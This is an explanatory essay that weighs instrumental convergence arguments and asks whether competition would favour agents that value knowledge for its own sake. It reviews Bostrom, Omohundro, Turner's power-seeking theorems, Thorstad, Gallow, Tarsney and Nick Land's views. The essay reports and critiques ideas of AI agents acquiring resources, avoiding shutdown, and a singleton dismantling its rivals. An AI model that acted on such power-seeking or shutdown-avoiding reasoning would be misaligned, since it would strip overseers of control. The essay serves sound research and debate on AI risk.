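# Does selection favour knowledge-seeking agents? Instrumental convergence and competition among advanced agents

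## The claim and the questions that decide it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as gathering resources, improving their tools and learning how the world works. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed it since about 2007, usually as a reason for caution about powerful machines with harmless-looking goals. Some also argue that if knowledge, invention and computing power help with nearly everything, the agents that pursue them hardest should outgrow the others, and agents that want intelligence for its own sake should eventually dominate, whatever people meant to build. Critics reply that wanting something for its own sake gives an agent no advantage over a rival that wants it because it is useful. Others doubt that competition among very capable agents would be strong enough, or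 last long enough, to select for particular goals.

Suppose two agents start with equal resources. One wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, and the other wants to understand the universe. For a long time an observer would struggle to tell them apart, because both would build telescopes and computers. The paperclip agent would use them to find iron and plan its mines, while the other would use them to learn. The disagreement is about which agent would control more of the world ten thousand years later, and why.

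Predictions about which agent would win rest on different premises. The curious agent might win because it will never lose interest in the investments that make an agent powerful. The two might draw because the paperclip agent can see equally well which investments are worthwhile. The paperclip agent might win because it stops studying a dead star once further study is no longer useful, while the curious agent carries on. Or the goals might hardly matter, and the winner would be whichever agent pulled ahead early through luck.

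### The terms

An *advanced agent* is a system, artificial or not, that plans towards goals at least as well as humans do. A human engineer who runs a steelworks counts, and so would a program that could run it as well as she does.

A *terminal goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), gives the example of plane passengers, who all have tickets though hardly any of them enjoy buying tickets. They bought them to get somewhere else. An agent whose terminal goal is to learn is a *knowledge-seeking agent*. The paperclip agent at its telescope seeks knowledge only instrumentally.

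*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals share many instrumental goals. A maker of paperclips and a maker of diamonds want very different end products, but both have a use for the most efficient way of moving energy around. Arbital gives a rough numerical definition based on the best available plan for every goal that an agent could feasibly pursue and that a computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long could express. A strategy, such as acquiring more energy, is convergent if at least 90 per cent of those plans fall under it. The count is a thought experiment, and Arbital describes the threshold as arbitrary. On this definition, the claim concerns most goals, so a few exceptions do not refute it.

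The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a machine of superhuman ability whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not imply that such a machine would be easy to build, common, or long-lasting. Bostrom himself notes that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

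*Selection* is change in a population that occurs because some inherited traits make their bearers grow or copy themselves faster. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) describes a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. He points out that in an environment full of shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would outbreed males like this one. Among advanced agents, the inherited trait could be a goal that a program copies into its successors, and growth could mean more energy or processors instead of more offspring.

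Selection removes only the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting now, but an agent that can inspect and rewrite itself can fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses this contrast to explain why self-improving machines would become more rational than evolved animals. The contrast also matters for whether selection favours knowledge-seeking agents, because an advanced agent that is falling behind may be able to see why and change its conduct without changing its ultimate goals.

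### Four claims that travel together

The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes the selection claim about agents that "arise, persist, self-improve, and compete in rich environments". It argues that, among these agents, goals that naturally work through intelligence and a growing understanding of the world "have a systematic Darwinian advantage over goals that do not". Arbital's entry takes the opposite view, arguing that the convergent strategies already include nearly everything an agent needs to survive and grow, so powerful survivors need not have survival, or anything like it, among their terminal goals.

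The two texts agree on a good deal. The essay accepts that very strange minds are possible, and it concedes that a paperclip agent could do science "for now" without valuing science. To find where they part, it helps to break the claim into four:

- **A.** Most goals give an agent a reason to seek knowledge, invention and computing power.
- **B.** Agents that seek more of these things gain ground on agents that seek less.
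- **C.** Agents that value them terminally gain ground on agents that use them as means.
- **D.** Agents that value them terminally therefore end up holding most resources.

Each of A, B and C can be true while the next claim is false, even though the list is easy to read as a single argument.

**From A to B.** An agent can have a reason to learn something and a stronger reason not to. The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts. In the standard formal model, Bostrom notes, this value is never negative, and it is zero for a fact that would change no decision. But the model leaves out the time, effort and storage that knowledge requires. His example of an animal that stops investing in thinking is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, cements itself there for good, and then digests part of its own brain.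 Every sea squirt has a use for a brain at some point in its life, so something like A is true of the whole population. Yet a sea squirt that kept its larval brain for life would go on feeding tissue it no longer needed and would presumably do worse than its neighbours, with more investment in thinking leading to less growth.

**From B to C.** Suppose that B is true and every extra telescope brings in at least as many resources as it uses. The paperclip agent can work this out, so it builds as many telescopes as the knowledge-seeking agent does, and the two grow at the same rate. B holds but C fails, because the agents act the same way despite wanting different things. Similarly, in the plane ticket example, a traveller doesn't have to value tickets for their own sake to get on a plane. Arbital adds that a separate desire for resources could even hinder the paperclip agent, because it might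 hoard what it should turn into paperclips.

A knowledge-seeking agent has a matching weakness. It will devote resources to learning facts that make it no stronger, such as the exact history of a star it will never use. These facts do as little for its growth as paperclips do for a paperclip maximiser's. A defender of C therefore has to find some difference in behaviour that arises because the goal is terminal. *No Strong Orthogonality* proposes a candidate, the effort of keeping the concept of a paperclip intact while the agent's whole picture of the world changes. That is at least the right kind of reason, but the essay doesn't estimate how much effort this would take.

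**From C to D.** Knowledge-seeking agents can increase their share of resources without ever holding most of them, because the competition can end early. Let *s*, the *growth advantage*, be the difference in growth rate per generation between two types of agent. Suppose knowledge-seeking agents have an advantage of one per cent (*s* = 0.01). Their holdings relative to the paperclip agent's then double about every 70 generations. If the paperclip agent begins with a hundred times as much, they need roughly 460 generations to draw level (the natural logarithm of 100, divided by *s*). But if the paperclip agent becomes a *singleton*, a single decision-maker with no rival able to challenge it, in generation 200 and dismantles its competitors, D never happens, even though C was true throughout the competition.

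*No Strong Orthogonality* treats this as the strongest objection it faces. It answers that a singleton must still watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, all of which take a great deal of thought. That is plausible, but it only shows that a singleton would need knowledge. The dispute is about whether it would come to want knowledge for its own sake, and a paperclip agent can keep watch over a galaxy for the sake of its paperclips. The race can also end less violently. Bostrom observes that if earlier agents have already secured the reachable resources of the cosmos, a late starter may find nothing left to colonise, however fast it could have grown.

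D might also come true without selection, because the people who build advanced agents prefer curious ones. That would not support the selection claim, which is about what happens whatever the builders intend.

None of the four contradicts the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom states it. A highly intelligent agent that only wants to count sand could exist and still lose to its rivals. *No Strong Orthogonality* accepts that such minds are possible, which it calls logical orthogonality, but rejects an empirical version on which arbitrary goals remain a plausible end point after realistic training, self-modification and competition. Arguing that intelligence and goals are independent "in principle", or that paperclip agents would be rare, therefore settles little here.

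### Where the dispute comes from

In this literature, the idea that nearly all goals share certain means begins with Omohundro (2007), *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, which listed four drives that self-improving systems would show: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The better-known Omohundro (2008), *The Basic AI Drives*, followed within months and described drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 Bostrom recast the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis and paired it with the orthogonality thesis. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, which people don't feel when they file their tax returns, for example. Nick Land, a British philosopher, then used Omohundro's list to argue against the orthogonality thesis. He wrote on his blog that "Omohundro drives exhaust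 the domain of real purposes", in a passage that Pollack quotes and disputes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. On this view, the supposed means are the only ends there are. The dispute resumed in September 2024, when Jessica Taylor, writing under her forum name, reviewed a collection of Land's posts (jessicata (2024), in *Book review*) on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. Taylor has also defended an intermediate position, the obliqueness thesis, on which an agent's beliefs and values do not separate cleanly. *No Strong Orthogonality* adopts that position and moves it closer to Land's.

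### The questions

The same answer can support one part of the claim and weaken another. If most goals call for telescopes and computers, then A holds, and the usual argument depends on A. But the more goals that call for them, the more agents will build them anyway, and the harder it will be for a knowledge-seeking agent to gain an advantage. If most goals don't call for them, the effects are also mixed. Agents with modest goals that need little knowledge might stay small, and agents that want more could outgrow them.

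The answer also depends heavily on whether an agent can copy any rival's way of gaining influence, whatever its own terminal goal (the *strategy-stealing assumption*). Part of the question can be tested by observation. *No Strong Orthogonality* names several results that would count against its thesis, including capable models that keep their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changes, and agents with narrow targets that routinely beat agents optimising for intelligence.

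| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do most goals call for knowledge, invention and computing power? | A stands, but rivals with other goals have the same reason to invest. | The usual argument loses its starting point, though unambitious agents may be easy to outgrow. |
| Does valuing intelligence for itself change an agent's conduct in a way that helps it grow? | C has a mechanism. | C fails, because agents that act alike grow alike. |
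| Can agents with other terminal goals keep up by copying? | C fails even if B is true. | C gains force, to the extent that copying falls short. |
| Can more thinking put an agent at a disadvantage? | B holds only up to a point, and an agent that loves learning may go past it. | B holds without limit. |
| Does selection act on advanced agents at all? | D stays open, and its fate depends on the strength of selection. | D does not follow, even if C would hold wherever agents compete. |
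| Is the growth advantage large enough, for long enough? | C leads to D. | Head starts and luck decide who holds most. |
| Do AI systems so far behave as the claim predicts? | The claim gains some support, though conduct alone rarely reveals whether a goal is terminal. | The claim rests on argument about agents that do not yet exist. |

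## Do most goals call for knowledge, invention and computing power?

Claim A, that most goals give an agent a reason to seek knowledge, invention and computing power, has three parts with rather different support. A mathematical theorem supports the part about knowledge. The part about invention rests on an argument about efficiency, and the part about computing power rests on an argument about resources that several authors have tried to prove in simplified models. Each part is harder to defend when the agent has to give up something else in exchange, since an agent would accept almost anything that required no sacrifice and did no harm.

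### Knowledge

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that evidence that takes no time or resources to gather never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will use it rationally. *Utility* is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and *expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is.

Suppose an agent has to choose between a risky option, which yields 100 or 0 with equal chance, and a safe option, which yields 40. Without more information, it takes the risky option and expects 50. Now suppose a free test reveals in advance what the risky option will yield. The agent takes the risky option if the result is 100 and the safe option if it is 0. Each result is equally likely, so the agent now expects 70, the average of 100 and 40, and the test is worth 20.

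If the safe option yields 0 instead of 40, the test is worth nothing. The agent can do no better than take the risky option whatever it learns, so it expects 50 with or without the test. The test is worth most, 25, when the safe option yields 50, which is also the expected value of the risky option. When the safe option yields 90, the test is worth only 5, because a good result improves the agent's outcome by 10 and has a one-half chance of occurring.

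Even free, relevant evidence that is right more often than not can be useless to an agent if it is too inaccurate to give the agent a reason to change its choice. With the safe payment back at 40, a test that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 10, but one that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing. After bad news from the weaker test, the risky option still has a 40 per cent chance of paying 100, so it is worth 40, the same as the safe option, and the agent has no reason to switch.

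The general proof is short. Let *a* stand for an act, *w* for a way the world might be, and *u*(*a*, *w*) for the utility of doing *a* if the world is *w*. Without evidence, the agent picks the act *a\** with the highest expected utility:

V(uninformed) = Σ_w P(w) u(a*, w)

Now suppose that the agent will first see one of several signals *e*, and will then pick the best act in the light of what it saw:

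V(informed) = Σ_e P(e) max_a Σ_w P(w|e) u(a, w)

The agent could ignore the signal and do *a\**. That policy is worth V(uninformed), because the probabilities after the signals average out to the probabilities before them. After each signal, the best act is at least as good as *a\**, so V(informed) can't be lower than V(uninformed). The two are equal only if *a\** is still a best act after every signal.

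Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts the same idea in terms of options. An agent that has looked at the evidence can still do anything it could have done without looking, since it can decide to act the same way whatever it sees. Looking can therefore widen its range of prospects but never narrow it. He applies this to cognitive self-improvement too, when it lets an agent get more out of evidence it already has.

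The theorem is about free evidence, and an agent that had to pay more than 20 for the perfect test in the example would do better to skip it. Sometimes there is also a cheaper substitute. Bostrom notes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence and knowledge of its own. (The running cost of thinking comes up again later, as a possible handicap in competition.)

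The proof also holds the payoffs fixed while the agent learns, but other agents can change them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the problem in 1971. Two farmers, for example, know that a flood will ruin one of their fields, but not which one. Both dislike risk, so they want to sign an agreement to share whatever harvest survives. If a forecast identifies the field before they sign, the farmer whose field will stay dry will refuse. The deal also fails if only one farmer buys the forecast and the other finds out that he has it, because she won't share with someone who may know that his own field will flood. Before the forecast appeared, each farmer would have paid to prevent it.

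Bostrom's list of the standard model's idealisations includes the assumption that agents are not transparent to one another. This assumption is awkward here because the selection claim is about agents that compete and presumably watch each other closely.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that wants only paperclips but gives up many of them to avoid learning something. Yesterday a perfectly reliable predictor studied the agent's program and gave it 100 paperclips if, and only if, the predictor foresaw that the agent would later hand one over. The agent can now give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant of the prediction. If it doesn't, it will learn the prediction, and handing over a paperclip will then look like a pure loss. The agent will refuse, the predictor will have foreseen the refusal, and the agent will end up with nothing. If it gives up the 90, it will later hand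 over the one paperclip, because doing so is excellent evidence that it has the 100, and it will finish with 9.

An agent that could commit to a plan would give up nothing to stay ignorant. It would hand over its one paperclip and finish with 99. The problem is therefore that the agent's future self will use the knowledge in a way its present self regrets. An advanced agent might learn to commit to its plans, which would narrow this exception but not solve the farmers' problem.

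Some agents want not to know certain things. The proof lets utility depend on acts and on the world, but not on the agent's own knowledge. Someone who wants a novel's ending to surprise her is worse off if she reads a summary, however little effort that takes. Other goals make knowledge an end in itself, and a later section covers those. Neither kind of goal weakens A much, because A is about most goals.

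Cognitive enhancement covers more than gaining information, and Bostrom allows that some agents have little reason to seek some kinds of it. Someone who thinks that rain tomorrow is 60 per cent likely, and that no rain is also 60 per cent likely, has incoherent beliefs. A bookmaker could sell her two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if it rains and the other paying a dollar if it doesn't, and she would lose 20 cents whatever the weather. But she loses only if she meets such a bookmaker and agrees to bet. An agent that never bets could save itself the effort of fixing the flaw.

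At the other extreme, Bostrom thinks that an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly if its goals were fairly unbounded and it had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. The whole accessible future would then depend on how well it thought. For both this agent and the careless forecaster, the value of better thinking depends less on the goal than on how many decisions it might still change and how large they are.

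### Invention

No theorem as tidy as Good's covers invention. Creativity was the last of the four drives that Omohundro listed in 2007, and it included developing new concepts, algorithms, theorems and devices. Bostrom's version is "technological perfection", which means finding more efficient ways to turn a given set of inputs into outputs that the agent values. For example, a software agent gains from algorithms that let it think faster on the same hardware, and an agent that builds things gains from methods that need less energy and cheaper materials. Both writers apply their arguments to many goals because neither argument depends on what the agent is building.

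Part of this follows from the reasoning about free evidence. An agent that gains a new method without spending resources can still use the old one, so the new one can only help. But new methods usually take resources. Bostrom lists those needed to obtain a technology, learn to use it and integrate it with the agent's other systems.

More creativity also eventually stops making an agent more efficient. A new method helps only if it beats the best one already in use, and for many tasks there is a limit to how good a method can get. Suppose a steelworks wastes 40 units of energy a year beyond the minimum that physics requires, and each research project uses 5 units and halves the remaining waste. The first project saves 20 units a year, the second 10, and the third 5. An owner who plans to close in a year stops after two projects, because the third would only break even. An owner with ten years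 left has reason to carry out six. An owner with a thousand such plants and the same ten years, who can use each discovery in all of them, has reason to carry out sixteen.

So patience and size give an agent more reason to invent, but in this example a thousandfold increase in size justifies only ten more projects. The steady halving is an assumption. If a discovery opened up a new field with its own inefficiencies, the halving would start again from the top, and nobody knows how many such fields are left. Still, an agent that uses invention as a means will invent less as its methods approach their limits. Near those limits, an agent that valued novelty for its own sake would mostly find new methods that work no better than the old ones.

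Other agents complicate matters here, as they do with knowledge. Bostrom's example is the Luddites, English handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms. The looms made textile production more efficient but threatened to make the weavers' skills worthless, so the weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to resist. They had the ordinary goal of earning a living, and whether the loom helped depended on who owned it.

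Even a singleton, which has no rivals, could have reasons not to develop some technologies. Bostrom suggests that it might foresee no use for them, or discount the future so steeply that no investment would be worthwhile. If it were unsure of its own stability, it might also avoid tools that would make rebellion easier. And it would lack one common reason to invent, which is that a rival might do so first. In a competitive world, that reason is strong and has little to do with the agent's terminal goal.

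### Computing power

Energy and matter are useful for almost anything, and an agent with mature technology could turn much of either into computers. Bostrom argues that more computing power would let a superintelligence run faster and for longer, or simulate whatever it wanted to exist. Spare resources could also go into backups and defences. He adds that even an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet would have a use for the rest of the cosmos, because it could build computers there to work out better ways of running the planet.

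Much depends on how many resources an agent must spend to acquire more. Bostrom expects this spending to become very low once an agent can build a self-replicating probe, since a single successful launch would start the colonisation of everything within reach. He also argues that impatience would not make an otherwise worthwhile launch not worth making. An agent that discounts the future heavily puts little present value on resources it will gain in a hundred million years, but it discounts the resources it will spend on launching probes at that time by the same factor.

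Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a model of the resource argument in 2015. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) restates and criticises the model. The model divides the universe into regions. In its simplest version, each region holds a row of bits, and the agent wants 1s, though it may care about some regions more than others. It can burn a 1 to gain a unit of energy and use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1.

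Suppose a near region holds three 0s, a far region holds three 1s, and the agent values each 1 in the near region at 1. If it gives the far region no weight, it will burn all three far bits to turn the near 0s into 1s, gaining 3. If it values each far bit at 0.5, it will still burn them, since each transfer loses 0.5 and gains 1. The agent leaves the far region alone only when it values a far bit more than a near one.

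Thorstad finds these results unsurprising and notes that the weights come from outside the model. A designer who cared about the far region could give it a large weight, and the agent would then carry resources into it. This is a serious problem for any argument that such an agent would be dangerous. It weakens A less, because the agent has a use for energy whichever region it prefers.

### Counting goals

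Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask which actions would be best for most of the goals an agent could have.

Suppose an agent that cares only about where it ends up reaches a fork. The left path leads to room X, where it will have to stay. The right path leads to a corridor with two doors, where it can choose to enter room Y or room Z and stay there. The agent could rank the three rooms in six ways.

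| Ranking, best first | Best first move |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | Left |
| X, Z, Y | Left |
| Y, X, Z | Right |
| Y, Z, X | Right |
| Z, X, Y | Right |
| Z, Y, X | Right |

Going right is best for four of the six rankings, although the rankings cover only the rooms, not the corridor. If the agent's reward in each room is a random number between 0 and 1, the room on the left is worth 1/2 on average, and the better of the two rooms on the right is worth 2/3. The best room's average would rise to 3/4 with three rooms on the right and 10/11 with ten, so each extra room adds less than the one before.

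Turner and colleagues define power along these lines. An agent's power in a state *s* is how well it could do from there on, averaged over the goals that it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts optimally, and R(s) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't influence. The discount rate γ, from 0 to 1, sets how much weight the agent gives later rewards. The factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

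Their central results apply this to larger environments. Suppose one action, A, leads to a set of possible futures that contains a copy of everything another action, B, leads to, perhaps with the states relabelled. If any assignment of rewards to states is shuffled in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour A as will favour B. Shutdown usually leaves an agent in a single state with no further choices, so for most assignments of rewards it is worse than almost any alternative.

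The tendency depends on the agent being patient. If the rewards are again random but γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state. Room X and the corridor are then equally likely to offer the better reward, so the preference for going right disappears.

These theorems are about keeping options open, and they don't include computing power, money or energy. As Thorstad observes, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. This is a reasonable guess, since someone with more computers can usually do more things, but supporting it requires an argument about what computers are good for, which we can't get from counting states.

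Thorstad illustrates a weakness in the counting itself with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of interconnected states that the agent can never leave. Each stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. The same problem arises at the fork. If the modeller divides room X into three alcoves and treats each as a separate final state, there are three final states on the left and two on the right. Going left is then best for three-fifths of the possible rankings, although the only change is that the modeller has described the left-hand room more finely.

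Defenders of the counting argument could reply that real agents wouldn't care which alcove they slept in. Thorstad agrees, but points out that this reply relies on knowing something about the agent's goals, and the argument was meant to work without such knowledge.

### Useful for many goals, sought by fewer agents

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence combines the idea that certain things would help with a wide range of goals and the idea that many agents will therefore pursue them. Gallow argues that the second doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow get what he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to secure it. Likewise, someone who would use a faster computer if she had one may have no good reason to build it.

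Thorstad also separates the claim that something would help with many goals (Goal Realization) from the claim that many agents would pursue it (Goal Pursuit). He adds a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

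Claim A falls between the two weaker claims. It requires agents to have a reason to seek computing power, but other reasons can outweigh that reason. Thorstad mostly criticises the catastrophic version, which A doesn't depend on. His bank example still matters for the next step in the argument. If agents usually have several goals, their reasons to expand may be real but too weak to have much effect on how fast they grow.

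In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad adds that artificial agents may understand the limits on a goal even when nobody spells them out. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best available, what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies and said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of how it would act, but the example shows how much the usual picture depends on agents with one goal and no scruples.

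Gallow also considers an agent whose desires are drawn at random. He proves that in a one-off choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-off choice leaves out any later decisions in which extra resources would help, so this result does not directly contradict the resource argument. The result also depends on his assumptions that no outcome can be expected to suit the agent better than any other, and that how much the agent likes one outcome gives no information about how much it likes the rest.

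That is fair if nothing is known about the agent. But it means that a world where the agent has more computers looks no more promising for it than one where it has fewer. An agent whose goals are drawn this way is as likely to dislike telescopes as to like them. "Most goals" in claim A presumably means goals more like making paperclips or curing diseases, where the result matters much more than how it is reached.

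With three or more options, or with choices spread over time, even Gallow's randomly drawn agent develops some biases, including one towards options that leave less to chance. A guaranteed outcome might suit the agent's desires extremely well or extremely badly, while a gamble over many outcomes averages out to something middling. The best of several options is more likely to come from the extremes, so it is more likely to be a predictable one. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example with three options, the agent has about a 38 per cent chance of choosing the most predictable and a 29 per cent chance of choosing the least. Gallow suspects that this bias counts slightly against cognitive enhancement and new technology, because their results are hard to foresee.

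The agent also tends to prefer choices that lead to further choices, for much the same reason that most rankings favour the corridor. But keeping options open can be very different from gathering resources. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or it can play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. More of its possible plans begin with the roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. In a comment on a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that the bias towards later choices makes an agent more likely to choose plans for gaining power, but that those plans are also less predictable, which makes it less likely to choose them. He had no idea which effect would be stronger.

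### When agents seek power by default

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the original idea, and he shows fairly precisely where it holds. He treats each choice as one between sets of *lotteries*, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set, so it matters what "larger" means.

In the clearest case, the larger set contains every lottery in the smaller one and extends beyond it in every direction. The agent can then improve on its previous favourite lottery by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. So an agent with any preferences at all will almost surely want the larger set, and it will accept at least some small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can increase power in this way, because they improve an agent's chances at whatever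 it attempts. He admits that this idealises a good deal. The approach avoids the problem with Dreamland, because the agent keeps all its old options and nobody has to decide how many states a room contains.

If the larger set merely contains more options, the result is weaker. Suppose that going up leads to a lottery with a 1/2 chance of a first prize, a 1/3 chance of a second and a 1/6 chance of a third. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same prizes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more options, yet an agent with random goals is no more likely to go down than up, because it goes up if it prefers the first prize to the second and down otherwise.

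Many pairs of options can't be ranked by power. An agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. One lets it rule out any outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it triple the chance of any one outcome relative to the rest, giving that outcome a 3/12 chance and each of the others 1/12. An agent that is happy with everything except a single disaster, which Tarsney calls easy to please, will rule out the disaster, because that guarantees a good result, while favouring another outcome gives only an 11/12 chance of one. A hard-to-please agent, which cares about only one outcome, will favour that outcome, since this gives it a 1/4 chance of success and ruling out another gives only 1/9. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what both kinds of agent would do.

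The argument is strongest where an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, unless the agent is already well off or would lose a lot by trying to get it. In a world of many strong agents, where none can get close to such power and trying to is dangerous, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

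This is a difficulty for the selection claim, which depends on competition among many agents. Bostrom also concedes that competitors of similar strength may not find expansion worthwhile. The reasons to gather knowledge and computing power are therefore clearest for an agent that has nearly won already, which is also when selection has the least effect.

One agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Knowledge can be shared in this way, since two agents can use the same theorem. Computing power usually can't, because processor time that one agent uses is lost to the other. If seeking computing power is common, it will therefore tend to bring agents into conflict, whereas seeking knowledge need not.

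### Which goals escape

Goals with a deadline are the easiest examples of goals that give an agent little reason to seek knowledge or computing power. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Any time it spent improving its mind or hoarding resources would delay the delivery. He also describes an agent whose only aim is to end its own existence, which has even less reason to acquire computing power if it can do so immediately.

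Bounded goals are less clear-cut. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check its count, and it would keep checking forever if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. Even a very small downside would eventually make it stop. Suppose the agent starts with a 1 per cent doubt about its count, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the downside of each check is as bad for the agent as losing a hundredth of a percentage point from its chance of success, it will stop after two.

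An agent content with a 99 per cent chance of having 32 paperclips wouldn't check even once. It wants the same number of paperclips as Bostrom's agent but differs in what it counts as good enough. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a related difficulty. Any argument for convergence needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. One obvious account is that promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved. On that account, another computer still promotes the goal of having 32 paperclips as long as any doubt remains, but this doesn't settle whether an agent would bother with so slight an improvement.

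Exceptions like these may be rare among all possible goals but common among the agents people build. Thorstad objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who do not pick goals at random, and many tasks people want machines to do resemble the errand for milk. But whoever sends the agent for milk may run a dairy that makes a million deliveries a year. The dairy has good reason to study traffic, improve its vans and buy computers to plan the routes, even if each delivery agent's goal is only to deliver one quart.

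## The argument that agents which value intelligence for itself will win

If most goals give an agent some reason to learn and to build computers, most agents will do a good deal of both. A defender of claim C then has to explain why an agent that loves learning should gain ground on one that learns for the sake of its paperclips. Nick Land offered an explanation in a series of blog posts, and *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* added an argument about costs. Neither sets the case out in steps, but the strongest version that draws on both goes roughly like this:

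1. Selection turns useful means into ends that agents pursue for their own sake.
2. No agent becomes highly intelligent, or stays so, unless it has a strong drive to think.
3. A drive that strong must be the agent's terminal goal.
4. Intelligence helps an agent in every environment, while other strengths help only in some.
5. An agent with a narrow terminal goal pays to keep it, and an agent that values intelligence for itself avoids those costs.
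6. Where agents compete, the costs add up, so agents that value intelligence for itself gain ground.

Steps 1 to 3 are about where such agents come from, and steps 4 to 6 are about why they would outgrow the others. The argument does not imply that the winners would be kind. When critics object that such agents would doom humanity, Land replies that this is no evidence against his view.

### Means that harden into ends

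Land writes in "Against Orthogonality", a post that Pollack quotes at length, "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Hypertrophy means overgrowth. Hunger fits this description well, since eating helped our ancestors to leave offspring, and we want dinner whether or not we plan to have children. Pollack dislikes Land's conclusion but finds this part plausible. He thinks that if nothing exists beyond nature, then love, loyalty and justice probably have a similar history.

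The same history also produced the sweet tooth and the sex drive, so it doesn't single out intelligence. *No Strong Orthogonality* concedes this and points to what people have built since. An alien looking at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would not take it for a way of storing calories or attracting mates. An urge to explore the next valley has somehow grown into a project to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The essay concludes that goals become more general as minds become more capable.

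Some human goals have clearly converged, but the essay's own examples of what people care about also include monasteries, animal welfare, fictional characters and chess. These are more varied than we would expect if all human goals converged on the same thing.

The reason evolution had to turn means into ends applies poorly to advanced agents. A mouse can't work out that eating today will give it more grandchildren, so natural selection could make mice eat only by making them hungry. An advanced agent can work out what its goals require, so it can build a telescope because the telescope will help, without valuing telescopes for themselves.

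Land also appeals to evolution's failure to make people want as many copies of their genes as possible. He takes it as a sign that nobody can harness a powerful mind to an outside goal. As Taylor points out in a review of Land's posts, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky cites the same failure to show how hard it is to give a machine the goals its makers intend. The example supports Yudkowsky's point better than Land's, because people never had the goal of copying their genes. It is evidence that installing a goal is hard, but little evidence about whether an agent would keep a goal it already had.

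### From a drive to think to thinking for its own sake

In "Stupid Monsters", Land argues that a superintelligent paperclip maker is unrealistic. He describes thinking at that level as "an action upon itself", so a mind capable of it would examine what it wants as well as how to get it. "Will-to-Think" adds that such a mind must want to think, since otherwise it would never make the effort.

Land develops this with a story about Gandhi. In the usual version, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone murdered, which illustrates why an agent would protect its present goals. Land's pill would instead make Gandhi far more intelligent, but it might also change what he wants, in ways he can't foresee without taking it. In Land's view, Gandhi can only take the pill or trust something above intelligence. Land calls refusal self-contradictory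 and, historically, unsustainable. Some will refuse the pill while others take it, and Land asks which side will win.

A reader of Taylor's review objected that Gandhi could instead compare several ways of becoming more intelligent and pick the one least likely to disturb his values, or first work out what preserving his values would mean. Taylor replied that the pill isn't very realistic, and that in practice thinking hard about such things changes people's values. The reader answered that some people think about the foundations of ethics and decide to keep the values they have.

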